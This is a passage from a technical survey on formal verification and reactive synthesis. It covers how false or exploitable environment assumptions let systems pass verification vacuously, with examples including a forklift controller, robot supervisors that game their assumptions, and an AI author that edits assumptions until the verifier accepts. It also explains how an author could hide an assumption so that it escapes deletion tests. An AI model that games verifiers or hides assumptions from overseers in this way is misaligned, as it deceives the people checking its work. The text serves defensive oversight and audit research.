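The plain search found between 10 and 896 different repairs for each specification. The count includes some equivalent repairs because it compares only their text. A designer may still face dozens of environment models that all make the check succeed, and success doesn't show which one describes the real environment. For a self-balancing robot, the same search also produced 401 self-contradictory refinements. A test for contradictions can remove these, but would leave in any refinements that are consistent but false.

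An assumption that makes a specification realizable can hide a decision that somebody has to make. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) describes a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is dangerous methane, since the pump could set off an explosion. No controller can do both if high water and methane occur together, so the specification is realizable only because it assumes that they never do. A repair loop that started without this assumption could easily add it, because the assumption rules out the obvious counterstrategy. But the conflict is between the guarantees, and somebody has to decide whether to risk a flood or an explosion. Georgescu and colleagues warn of a general risk that "assumptions are engineered primarily to support controller realisability" and don't describe the real environment.

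An AI author that edits its environment model until the verifier accepts is running much the same loop, but it has more reason to add false assumptions. A synthesis tool only has to exclude enough environments for some system to be able to succeed, while an AI author that wants to keep the code it has written must exclude every environment that defeats that code. For the careless file agent, that means assuming that every request succeeds.

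Hardware engineers have automated a procedure even closer to the AI author's situation. *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* starts with a finished design that fails verification and attributes most false failures to a model with too few constraints. The tool collects several counterexamples to the same property, extracts candidate assumptions and gives the user a small number to review. If the design really is faulty, an assumption that removes the counterexamples also hides the fault. The reviewer is therefore the main safeguard, and an AI author working alone has no reviewer. Alur and colleagues likewise expect the user to check each repair against the intended design.

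Adding assumptions is less of a problem when the environment is another component under construction, because that component can be built to satisfy them. *Pattern-Based Refinement of Assume-Guarantee Specifications in Reactive Synthesis*, by Alur, Moarref and Topcu, refines the assumptions and guarantees of several components together, so an assumption added for one component can become a guarantee that its neighbour is synthesized to meet. This method can't impose guarantees on a system the developers don't control, such as a customer's server.

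### Ranking the candidates

When many assumptions are sufficient, researchers usually prefer the weakest, because a system built on it works in the widest range of environments. Implication is the safest way to compare two assumptions, but often neither implies the other, as with the two unreliable servers. Counting the moves each assumption forbids always allows a comparison, but it can mislead. Brenguier shows this with a game from the 2008 paper, where two assumptions forbid one move each, but one is stronger because forbidding its move also makes the other move unreachable.

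Cavezza and colleagues measure the weakness of a GR(1) condition with a pair of Hausdorff dimensions. For the simple invariants here, both express how fast the number of permitted sequences grows, and a higher number means a weaker assumption. A server with three possible answers can produce 3ⁿ sequences of n answers, and an assumption that permits roughly 3^(dn) of them has dimension d. "Every request succeeds" has dimension 0. "No request times out" permits 2ⁿ sequences, so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. "Any three answers in a row include a 'done'" has a dimension of about 0.82, and making no assumption gives a dimension of 1.

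Comparing fairness conditions requires the second number. GF done and GF(done ∨ failed) both have dimension 1, because a random sequence satisfies each with probability 1, so the measure compares the dimensions of the sets they exclude. GF done excludes the sequences that contain no "done" from some point on, which have dimension 0.63. GF(done ∨ failed) excludes only those that end in unbroken timeouts, which have dimension 0. The measure therefore ranks GF done as the stronger assumption.

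This ranking respects implication and also orders many conditions that implication can't compare. Georgescu and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the size of a difference between two scores means anything. A more serious problem for an overseer is that the dimensions describe long-run behaviour. The assumption "the first thousand requests succeed" therefore scores the same as no assumption, even though an agent that makes only a thousand requests could rely on it completely.

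*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) computes an assumption that meets a fixed standard instead of searching for the weakest one. An adequately permissive assumption is sufficient for the system to meet its guarantees, can be satisfied by the environment whatever the system does, and excludes no behaviour in which the guarantees hold. Like the 2008 algorithm, this one starts with the states from which the system and environment could succeed by cooperating, and forbids environment moves that leave those states. It then adds conditions on which moves the environment may or must make infinitely often. The conjunction of all these conditions is an adequately permissive assumption.

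"Every request succeeds" fails this standard. If the server fails once and the agent tries again, both guarantees can hold although the assumption is false. An overseer could look for such a sequence without examining the agent's code. But GF done fails too, because an agent that never starts a move meets both guarantees without ever receiving "done". A failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the author was gaming the verifier. A false assumption can also pass, since "If the agent keeps asking, 'done' comes again and again" meets the standard but is false of a server that has shut down for good.

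### Adapting after an assumption fails

Georgescu and colleagues start with a realizable GR(1) specification and a short record of the real environment violating one of the specification's assumptions. They aim to weaken the assumptions enough to allow the recorded behaviour and, if necessary, to weaken the guarantees until the specification is realizable again. Assuming nothing and guaranteeing nothing would always achieve this, so most of the paper is about which solution to prefer.

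One example is an arbiter that shares a bus between two devices. It must answer every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, but somebody switches it off. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting while inactive. Georgescu and colleagues propose two alternatives that keep all the guarantees. The first assumes that the arbiter is active again and again, rather than always, which is a real improvement. The second assumes that the arbiter is active whenever it grants access. This is logically equivalent to the rule against granting while inactive, so the repair assumes one of the guarantees it is supposed to preserve. Comparing the guarantees before and after the repair would show no loss.

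When two solutions have the same guarantees, the paper prefers the one with stronger assumptions, contrary to the usual preference for weak ones. The paper argues that a single observation is little evidence about what else the environment might do, since several incompatible ways of weakening an assumption may fit it. If an engineer picks a very permissive one and the next unexpected behavior is of a different kind, the assumptions must be weakened further to allow both, and the system may have to give up a guarantee that a more cautious choice would have preserved.

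This makes sense for a system that someone monitors and updates, but it is a poor way to judge an untrusted author. After one timeout, it would select "every request succeeds except for one timeout" over "'done' comes again and again". An author looking for an easy proof would make the same choice, ruling out everything not yet observed.

In all five case studies, which included the arbiter and the mine pump, the method found a solution that the paper's own ordering ranks above those obtained by simply deleting formulas. The study didn't test the new assumptions against later behaviour of a real environment. For the mine pump, the search went through 809 unrealizable and 3,762 realizable specifications. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method too slow to use while a system is running and suggest preparing adaptations for likely failures in advance. Preparation matters most where a single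 violation does lasting harm, as with the careless file agent, which has already deleted the file by the time a log shows its first "failed" answer.

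## Systems that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false

Even when an assumption is reasonable, a system that can make it false may pass verification without meeting its guarantees. For example, the assumption GF done says that the server answers "done" infinitely often, but the server answers only when the agent requests a copy. If the agent starts a move and never sends a request, no "done" arrives and the assumption is false. A verifier that checks only the implication Ass → Gua will then accept the agent even if it leaves the move unfinished forever or deletes the original.

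The previous section's slightly weaker assumption is that "done" comes again and again if the agent keeps asking (GF request → GF done). This closes the loophole because the assumption stays true when the agent stops asking. The agent therefore still has to meet its guarantees, and abandoning a move violates one of them.

An author can exploit GF done without writing anything that looks false. Someone who runs the server would probably approve the assumption, because the server's logs are full of "done" answers. An attempt to prove it formally would fail, because a server that receives no requests doesn't satisfy it. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude such assumptions by requiring that the environment can satisfy them whatever the system does. One of their examples assumes that the system's own output eventually comes on, and the system violates this assumption by keeping the output off.

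### The coach who injures a player

Bloem and colleagues compare the problem to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, on the reasonable condition that no player is injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard to win or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Their paper uses payoff tables to show how outcomes rank under different approaches. The table below combines three of these tables. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

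| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions fail, guarantees fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication, injuring a player is as good as winning. Under the error-resilient payoffs, winning is better than injuring a player, but injuring a player is still better than losing fairly. Injuring a player is the worst outcome only under the cooperative payoffs.

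Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a desirable system:

- **Be Correct:** meet the guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- **Don't be Lazy:** meet the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even after an assumption fails.
- **Never Give Up:** if some environment behaviour could defeat the system, still try to meet the guarantees in case that behaviour doesn't occur.
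- **Cooperate:** where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

If the server may fail forever, no file agent can be sure of finishing a move, but an agent that keeps asking will succeed with most real servers. An agent that stops asking violates the goal "Never Give Up". If the specification assumes GF done (that done holds infinitely often), the agent also violates the goal "Cooperate". A specification that says only that the assumptions imply the guarantees requires just correctness. Bloem and colleagues reviewed ten alternatives to this implication and found none that achieves all four of their goals.

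### What strict semantics prevents

GR(1) synthesis tools usually interpret the implication more strictly. The system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. It can't violate them just because the environment will break a liveness assumption later.

Bloem and colleagues show the effect with a client that sends requests (r) and a system that sends grants (g). The specification assumes that the client sends requests infinitely often, GF r, and that after each request it waits for a grant before sending another. The guarantee is G(r → X g), a grant in the step after every request. Under the plain implication, a system that never sends a grant satisfies this specification, because after one request the client must wait forever and the two assumptions can't both hold. Under the strict reading, this system fails because it misses a grant while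 the client is still obeying the waiting rule.

If the guarantee is changed to G(r → F g), so that a grant only has to come eventually, the system that never grants satisfies the specification even under the strict reading. The guarantee is now a liveness property, so there is no step at which the system has definitely violated it.

The same is true of the file agent, which under the strict reading can't use a violation of GF done to justify deleting an uncopied file but can still leave every move unfinished. The strict reading also doesn't help when a safety assumption is too strong. If the specification assumes that every request succeeds, the server's first "failed" answer breaks that assumption before the careless agent deletes the file, so the deletion still satisfies the specification.

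### Checking whether the system can break an assumption

Klein and Pnueli (2010) called an environment well-separated if the system can't force it to violate its assumptions, and they proposed checking this with a modified game. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, distinguished several ways in which a specification can fail the check and computed strategies that show how the system forces the violation. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, a study of software that supervises robots, added their algorithm to a synthesis tool called slugs. It works as follows:

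1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove the system's starting conditions and safety guarantees, and replace its liveness guarantees with GF false, a goal that no system can meet.
3. Solve the game as usual. Since the system can't meet its goal, it can win only by making an assumption fail.
4. If the system can win from any state that the environment can reach while obeying its starting conditions and safety assumptions, the specification is not well-separated.
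5. To find the cause, repeat the check on smaller sets of assumptions until removing any one of them would make the problem disappear. The remaining set is called a core.

The results for four assumptions about the file server show why step 4 covers later states as well as the start.

| Assumption | At the start | After a "failed" answer | Well-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF done | Agent can break it by never asking | Agent can break it by not asking again | No |
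| G(request → F done) | Server can satisfy it by never failing | Agent can break it by not asking again | No |
| GF request → GF done | Server can satisfy it | Server can still satisfy it | Yes |
| G(request → X done) | Server can satisfy it by never failing | Server has already broken it | Yes |

The assumption G(request → F done) means that a "done" eventually follows every request. A server that never fails satisfies it whatever the agent does. But once the server has failed a request, only another request can lead to a "done", so the agent can make the assumption false by never sending another.

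The check for well-separation tests whether the system can break an assumption, not whether the assumption is true. In the last row, "Every request succeeds" is well-separated because the agent can't make the server fail, but it is also the assumption that lets the careless agent pass.

Maoz and Ringert ran their tools on 79 specifications and concluded that the defect is "a common problem". Their finding is about specifications, so it shows how often the loophole exists but not how often synthesized systems use it. The forklift and robot-supervisor studies below provide evidence that systems have used it.

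### The forklift that stopped for good

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a Lego robot with four sensors and three motors and synthesized its control software. The forklift had to keep picking up cargo at one station and delivering it to another. An early version of the specification included these two assumptions:

- While the forklift is standing still, the reading of its station sensor doesn't change.
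- If the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

The specification assumed that driving forward would eventually take the forklift away from a station, and that its sensor reading couldn't change while it stood still. Both are sensible descriptions of a forklift. The synthesized controller drove forward at a station and, if the forklift was still there one step later, stopped it forever. The sensor reading then couldn't change, so the forklift never left the station. Because this made the first assumption false, the controller no longer had to deliver anything.

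To find the cause, the researchers had their tool label each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it. A transition could satisfy a liveness condition, work towards one, or prevent the environment from satisfying one of its own liveness conditions. The researchers saw from the labels that the stop was of the last kind, and they rewrote the assumption. Other assumptions in the final specification include explicit exceptions. For example, one is that a loaded forklift driving forward eventually finds a station unless it stops or reverses, so stopping doesn't violate the assumption.

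The early controller had only 80 states, few enough to inspect by hand. The final controllers for the two versions of the forklift had 3,412 and 2,888 states, which was too many. Maoz and Ringert wanted a tool that would find forced violations automatically and let an engineer decide whether each one was intended.

The forklift also got stuck for other reasons. One version relied on the overly strong assumption that turning always clears the distance sensor in the next step. The researchers inspected the controller and found nothing wrong, but in a corner of the room the real forklift turned, faced another wall and stopped. In another version, the sensor falsely detected a station, the forklift stopped to unload, and the next reading showed no station. This broke the assumption that the reading doesn't change while the forklift stands still, and the forklift kept stopping in an endless loop.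 The forklift looked motionless in all three cases, but only the early controller had caused the violation itself.

### Robot supervisors that never reach their goal

Conner and colleagues synthesized supervisors, state machines that select which of a robot's capabilities to activate next, such as moving, grabbing an object or placing it. Each attempt to use a capability ends in "completed" or "failure". If attempts can keep failing forever, no supervisor can guarantee success, so the specification has to address retries.

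The Fair-Outcome approach adds an assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed. If a means that the supervisor activates a capability and c means that the capability reports completion, the assumption is GF(a → X c). This is too weak for some tasks, in which the supervisor has to log each failure before trying again. During the logging step, a is false, so a → X c is true. The environment can therefore satisfy the assumption even if every attempt fails, which makes the specification unrealizable.

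A natural repair is to add a flag p that turns on with an attempt and stays on until the capability succeeds. The assumption becomes GF(p → X c), which the logging step no longer satisfies. This makes the specification realizable, but the new assumption has nearly the same weakness as G(request → F done). If the supervisor stops trying after a failure, p stays on and the capability can never complete. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

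Synthesis has produced supervisors that use this loophole. In a simulated task, a robot had to carry butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. One synthesized supervisor could enter a loop of three states in which it repeatedly activated "place item" and never activated "move robot" again. The researchers ran this task 44 times with the repaired assumption, using two ways of encoding the supervisor's choices and 22 orderings of the variables for each. All 44 supervisors were formally correct, but each contained a region from which it could never finish the task.

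They also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor must keep retrying any capability whose flag is on. The supervisor they tested still contained the trap, because a supervisor that breaks the assumption no longer has to meet the new guarantee. The time and memory used in synthesis did not give a clear warning either. Synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long as for specifications that produced working supervisors, but peak memory use was within 6%.

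The alternative, called System-Goal, doesn't assume that retries succeed. Instead, it weakens the guarantee to require only that, again and again, either the supervisor reaches the goal or some attempt fails. If only finitely many attempts fail, the supervisor must reach the goal. If failures never stop, it may never get there, even if some attempts succeed in between. Readers can see this concession in the guarantee.

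The study made six comparisons across four kinds of task.

| Task | System-Goal, no flag | Fair-Outcome, no flag | Fair-Outcome with flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine, no failures | Works | Works | Works |
| Coffee machine with failures | Works | Works | Works, but not well-separated |
| River-crossing puzzle | Works | Unrealizable | Works, but not well-separated |
| Delivery robot, no doors | Works | Unrealizable | Goal-unreachable trap |
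| Delivery robot with doors | Works | Unrealizable* | Goal-unreachable trap* |
| Quadcopter | Works | Works | Goal-unreachable trap |

*Result for one encoding only, because synthesis with the other didn't finish within ten hours.

"Works" means the researchers obtained an executable supervisor. The quadcopter's goal was to finish the mission or stop in a programmed way after a failure, so a supervisor could succeed by aborting. This helps explain why Fair-Outcome worked for the quadcopter without the flag. System-Goal without the flag was the only formulation that produced executable supervisors for all six comparisons under both encodings.

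### Auditing the finished system

Conner and colleagues found the traps with an auditor, a program that examines the synthesized supervisor itself. The designer tells the auditor which states or events count as reaching the goal. The auditor then works in two stages:

1. It explores every state that the supervisor can reach and reports any state with no way forward and any violation of the protocol, such as activating two capabilities at once.
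2. It groups the states into cycles and reports any cycle from which no path leads to a cycle that contains the goal.

Both stages take time proportional to the size of the graph. The researchers' software does not produce an executable supervisor if the auditor finds a fault, whereas a failed well-separation check only triggers a warning.

Every trap in the study came from a specification that was not well-separated, but several specifications with that defect produced supervisors that passed the audit. Some warnings were also artefacts of the well-separation check. For example, one assumption for the delivery robot was that it never carries two items at once. The supervisor wasn't allowed to grab an item while carrying another, but the check removes the system's safety guarantees, so it reported a way to break the assumption that the real supervisor could never use. The researchers rewrote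 this rule and five similar ones to restrict the next state instead of the current one, which removed the warning in all seven configurations they tested and left the supervisors unchanged.

A clean audit shows that a path to the goal always exists. It doesn't prove that the system will reach the goal, because the system could repeat a cycle forever without leaving it.

The auditor is useful to an overseer because it takes the goal directly from the designer, so the system must still reach the goal when a liveness assumption is broken. But the auditor's graph contains only the environment moves that the safety assumptions allow. If the file agent's author assumes that every request succeeds, the graph contains no "failed" answers, and the careless agent passes. An overseer who doesn't trust the author would have to include in the graph every answer the real server can give.

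### Synthesis that leaves the environment a way to comply

Other researchers have changed the synthesis algorithm so that it doesn't produce such systems. Bloem and colleagues describe two definitions by D'Ippolito and colleagues (2013). An assumption-preserving system never prevents the environment from satisfying the assumptions. A best-effort system may do so, but only if every other system that achieves the guarantees would too. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize "kind" controllers, which don't prevent the environment from satisfying the assumptions even when the specification would let them.

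Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, require a similar property that they call non-conflictingness. Let L(f) be the set of infinite plays that can occur when the system follows strategy f, let L(A) be the set of plays that satisfy the environment's liveness assumptions, and let pfx give the finite beginnings of a set of plays. The strategy is non-conflicting if

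pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)).

The condition requires that, whatever has happened so far, the environment can still satisfy its assumptions. An agent that gives up after a "failed" answer violates this condition under the assumption GF done, because "done" can then never occur again. The condition depends on what could still happen, so a single run can't show whether a strategy meets it. It also can't be added to the specification as another GR(1) formula, so the researchers had to change the algorithm.

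A maze of six cells, shared by a robot and a moving obstacle, illustrates the problem. The robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, and the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. Both have to use the same passage in the middle. With the standard algorithm, the synthesis tool slugs produced a robot that waits for the obstacle to leave its corner and then parks in that corner for ever. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the passage instead. In both cases the obstacle can't keep visiting its two corners, so the assumption is false and the specification no longer requires the robot to keep visiting its own. The new algorithm produces a robot that waits for the obstacle to pass and then carries on.

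The new algorithm has the same worst-case growth in running time as the standard one, but it was about ten times slower in the experiments. In a maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to produce a blocking strategy with 64 states, and the new one took 201 seconds to produce a non-conflicting strategy with 5,799 states. Blocking became impossible when the obstacle was allowed to move two cells at a time and jump over the robot. The standard algorithm then took 37 seconds to produce a strategy with 3,926 states, and the new one took 163 seconds to produce one with 6,000 states. So much of the original difference in size arose because blocking the obstacle is simpler than doing the task. If the same is true of other tasks, any search that favours short or easily found solutions will tend to find the blocking ones first.

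Non-conflictingness guarantees only that the environment has some way to comply, and the real environment may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that must return to a corner to recharge its battery before it can continue. The robot might leave the direct route open but block the way to the charger. Similarly, an agent could leave a server only one way to comply, which the real server can't carry out.

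An overseer who receives a finished agent can't choose the synthesis algorithm, but can check the agent for the same property. If the agent is finite-state, a model checker can determine whether every reachable state still has a continuation that satisfies the assumptions. This complements the auditor, which checks whether the goal remains reachable but not whether the environment can still satisfy the assumptions.

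### Building both sides together

Cooperative methods go further and rely on the environment to help meet the specification. In the most extreme form, an algorithm builds the system and its environment together so that the pair meets the specification. Bloem and colleagues object that the system is then guaranteed to work only with that exact environment. In the file agent example, such an algorithm could pair the careless agent with a server that never fails. The pair would lose no files, but the agent would be no safer with a real server.

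Assume-guarantee synthesis, which Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed in 2007, avoids this. It also builds both components, but each must keep working if the other is replaced by any version that meets its own specification. Some specifications therefore have no solution. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, one component must send a signal again and again, but never twice in a row, and the other must repeat each signal one step later. Assume-guarantee synthesis can solve this, but it fails if the second component must also send a signal at least every second step. A pair of components can still meet that specification together, but the first could be replaced by one that sends signals less often and still satisfies its own specification, and the second would then fail.

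Another method, cooperative reactive synthesis, tries to enforce both the assumptions and the guarantees. If that is impossible, according to Majumdar and colleagues, it produces a system that meets its guarantees when the environment cooperates in the right way. None of these methods can make an outside service cooperate.

### Behaving well after an assumption fails

Robust synthesis deals with what a system does after an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that serves two clients but can't grant both requests at once, so it assumes that the clients never send requests at the same time. If they ever do, a robust system ignores one request and then continues normally, instead of giving up as the flight control system may do when the 101st plane arrives.

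There are several ways to require this. A k-resilient system must meet its guarantees even if the environment violates safety assumptions up to k times between periods of normal behaviour long enough for the system to recover. Other methods count violations by both the system and the environment, and limit the system's violations relative to the environment's. In a third approach, the controller monitors whether the environment is following a strategy that could defeat it, and calls a human operator several steps before a failure could occur.

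These methods would have suited the forklift with the faulty station sensor, which stopped forever after a brief error. They are less useful against an agent that stops asking for copies. No finite log can show that a liveness assumption has failed, and the robust methods that Bloem and colleagues describe for specifications with liveness assumptions rely on those assumptions always holding, so an agent that itself violates the liveness assumption GF done would never trigger a recovery.

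### When breaking an assumption is acceptable

Bloem and colleagues accept that a forced violation may be intended if the environment really is an adversary. For example, the specification of a login system might assume that an attacker keeps guessing passwords. A system that locks the attacker out makes this assumption false, which is what its owner wants. But if the environment is another part of the same product, forcing that part to violate its specification damages the whole product.

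A violation may also be unavoidable, which is why the best-effort definition allows it when no system could meet the guarantees otherwise. Or it may be harmless. A file agent that finishes every move it has started and then shuts down makes GF done false but loses no files. Changing the assumption to GF request → GF done lets the verifier distinguish this agent from one that gives up halfway through a move. Both agents stop making requests, so neither breaks the new assumption. The verifier then has to check what each one did, and it passes only the agent that finished its moves.

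## Tests that reveal a vacuous pass or an unneeded assumption

An overseer can test an environment model by changing the specification or the code and rerunning the verifier. If the proof still succeeds after a change that should break it, part of the specification has no effect on the result. These tests require only the specification, the system and the verifier, and no information about the real environment.

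### Contradictions and unreachable situations

The easiest test is to have a solver check whether all the assumptions can hold at once, which catches contradictions such as the one about the file server's first "done".

Consistent assumptions can still exclude every situation a guarantee covers, as the assumption in Shashank's queue example did. To catch this, the overseer can use the verifier to look for a run in which the situation named in the guarantee arises. If no such run exists, the proof gives no evidence about how the system handles that situation.

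The company Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The verifier automates a test of this kind by adding the statement "assert false" to each rule. Any run that reaches this statement makes the altered rule fail. If the altered rule passes, no run reaches the statement, so the original rule was vacuous.

Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example of a rule that a human reviewer could easily approve. Its two written requirements, that the recipient's balance is zero and that the amount is positive, are consistent with each other. The rule then deposits money, transfers it to the recipient, and asserts that the recipient now has money. But the two calls share a variable that includes the payment attached to each call. The deposit aborts if the payment is zero and the transfer aborts if it isn't, so no run reaches the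 assertion.

### Replacing part of a property

Vacuity detection extends this idea to every part of a property. Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 1997 and published a fuller account in 2001. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, the IBM method finds temporal properties that pass because a condition in them never comes true. Kupferman and Vardi later gave a more general definition, under which a property passes vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the outcome.

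To test one part of a property, the verifier replaces it with true or false, whichever makes the property harder to satisfy. In p → q, the verifier would replace p with true or q with false, depending on which it is testing. If the property still passes, it would pass with anything in that part's place, so the part made no difference to the result.

Take the property "every request is granted", G(request → F grant), and an environment model in which the client never sends a request. There are two replacements to try:

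- Replacing F grant with false gives G(request → false), which means that no request ever comes. This passes in the model, so the original proof did not depend on whether the system grants anything.
- Replacing request with true gives GF grant, which means that grants come again and again whether or not anybody asks. A system that never grants fails this version.

If the system still passes after even one replacement, the pass is vacuous, but that doesn't always mean something is wrong. For example, a system that gives each client a grant in turn, without waiting for requests, still passes after the second replacement and serves every client. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless.

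Beer and colleagues reported that, in their experience, typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs. This rough figure comes from one company's hardware projects in the 1990s. It also covers faults in the designs and properties, so it doesn't show how often the environment model was the cause. Vacuity can also persist in deployed software. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing specifications, describes a verified smart contract from Notional Finance in which manual inspection had missed a double-spending vulnerability. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, so a faulty implementation could pass verification.

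The same replacements work on the whole implication Ass → Gua. Replacing the guarantees with the constant `false` tests whether any run of the system satisfies the assumptions. Under the assumption GF done, this exposes a file agent that never sends a request, because "done" never occurs in its runs. It doesn't expose an agent that gives up after its first "failed" answer, because that agent still has runs in which the server never fails. Finding that loophole requires the well-separation check.

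Commercial model checkers now routinely run vacuity checks. *Bounded Loops* points out that the software around AI agents has no equivalent. The "specification" there is often a command or test suite that must succeed before the agent's work counts as finished, and no tool checks whether the test exercised anything.

### Vacuity without a system

Reactive synthesis at first has no system on which to test the altered property, so *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008) defines vacuity for the specification alone. A specification is inherently vacuous if it can be changed into a simpler, equivalent one. The paper proves that this is true exactly when the specification holds vacuously in every system.

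*Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) adapts the definition to specifications with separate assumptions and guarantees. One kind of vacuity is an element that adds nothing to the rest of the specification. If the file agent's author assumes that every request succeeds and that no request times out, the second assumption is redundant. Another kind is a value that a variable can never take under the specification. If the server answers only when asked, "every request succeeds" means that it never answers "failed", so the author could delete "failed" from the list of answers without changing what the specification allows.

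Maoz and Shalom tested their method on benchmark specifications from earlier research and found that vacuities are common. For each vacuity, they compute a vacuity core that shows where it comes from. Deleting vacuous elements can make synthesis significantly faster. Most of this redundancy is probably harmless, but a redundant value such as "failed" deserves attention because it means the environment model excludes an answer its author knew about.

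### Removing assumptions one at a time

The overseer can delete each assumption in turn, or equivalently replace it with true, and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, that assumption was unneeded. If it fails, the verifier usually produces a counterexample, which shows a failure that the assumption had ruled out. For the careless file agent, deleting "every request succeeds" gives a counterexample with three events: the agent requests a copy, the server returns "failed", and the agent deletes the original.

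In synthesis, an assumption can be tested by removing it and checking whether any system could still meet the guarantees. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe this as a folklore technique and consider it too coarse, because an assumption that isn't needed for success may still let the system succeed from more situations or reach its goal with less waiting. They call an assumption superfluous only if it is unnecessary for success and has neither of these benefits.

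Their example is a robot that travels between two corners of a room with two doors. The specification assumes that each door is open again and again, but the robot can do its job without either assumption. The finer tests show that the assumption about the bottom door helps the robot reach both corners sooner, while the one about the top door makes no difference in any controller the synthesis tool would build. An engineer might then delete the top-door assumption, or realize that the specification is missing a task that uses that door.

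Ehlers and Raman also measure how many violations of an assumption a system can tolerate. In one example, a robot must make a delivery next to an obstacle whenever it receives a "moveit" signal, which may come only after the robot has signalled "ready". The designer would expect the robot to tolerate one error in its movements, but the analysis gave five. The specification did not require the robot to signal "ready", so it could avoid the delivery and stay away from the obstacle. Adding that requirement reduced the number to one. A better result than expected can therefore indicate a missing guarantee.

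Deleting one assumption at a time can mislead if two assumptions rule out the same failures. Suppose the careless agent's author writes both "every request succeeds" and "the server never answers 'failed' or 'timed out'". The proof still passes if either one is deleted, so both look unnecessary, although the agent can't pass without at least one of them. An author could hide an assumption this way on purpose. When the overseer finds an assumption that looks unneeded, they should leave it out while testing the rest.

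### Cores

Cumulative deletion leaves a core. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) defines a core as a set that meets some criterion although none of its proper subsets does. The definition applies to any criterion that a set still meets after gaining members. Sufficiency for a proof is such a criterion, because adding an assumption never invalidates a proof.

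A specification can have several cores. An assumption belongs to all of them exactly when deleting it alone breaks the proof, because if the proof survives the deletion, the remaining assumptions contain a core without it. In the example with two equivalent assumptions, each forms a core by itself, so no assumption belongs to both cores, which is why the simple test found nothing.

Maoz and Shalom mainly look for cores, which are sets of guarantees that no system can meet. A specification for a three-floor lift had six cores, and all six included the rule against moving up without a request. An engineer who wants to repair the specification by changing only one guarantee therefore has to change that rule. Most of the specifications they tested had more than one core, and their algorithm for finding all cores also works for assumptions. Having several cores of assumptions can help an overseer,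 who needs to confirm the assumptions in only one core and can choose the easiest.

Testing n assumptions one by one takes n runs of the verifier. QuickXplain, a divide-and-conquer method, needs on the order of k + k log(n/k) runs, where k is the size of the largest core. If a proof depends on one of 1,000 assumptions, QuickXplain takes roughly ten runs instead of 1,000. Siemens, which sells a hardware verifier, says that finding the one constraint that makes a property vacuous takes at most 15 runs for 1,000 constraints.

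The solver inside a verifier can shorten the search further. Many verifiers prove a guarantee by having a solver show that the assumptions, the system and the opposite of the guarantee can't all be true together. The solver can also list a contradictory subset of these statements, called an unsatisfiable core. The proof doesn't need any assumption outside the core. If the core contains 12 of 1,000 assumptions, the overseer can discard the other 988 after one run. Some of the 12 may still be unnecessary, so the overseer should test them by deletion.

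Developers also use deletion to tidy up proofs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) shorten what a language model has written by removing pieces as long as the program verifies just as quickly without them.

### Mutation testing

Certora warns that its vacuity check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, because the check passes if even one input reaches the assertions. It recommends also using mutation testing, which in ordinary software development measures the quality of a test suite. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing < with <=, and counts how many of the changed programs, called mutants, fail a test. For verified software, the specification takes the place of the test suite.

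*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies this to Dafny programs. One example program returns the elements two arrays share. Deleting the code that adds elements to the result makes the program always return an empty list, but it still verifies, because the specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result.

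The tool can make 40 kinds of change, which the researchers drew from mutation tools for other languages and from 1,475 bug fixes in public Dafny projects. They applied it to 794 programs, which gave 118,458 pairs of original and mutant. They examined 284 surviving mutants by hand and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code on average. The manual check is necessary because a mutant may survive only because it behaves exactly like the original.

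*DafnyCert* (2026) automates that judgement. It certifies a specification as weak only if it finds a different program that also verifies and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The precondition must allow that input, and the paper notes that restrictive preconditions make suitable inputs hard to generate. The extreme case, "requires false", allows no inputs, so this method could never certify the specification as weak. Plain mutation testing would expose the flaw immediately, because every mutant would verify.

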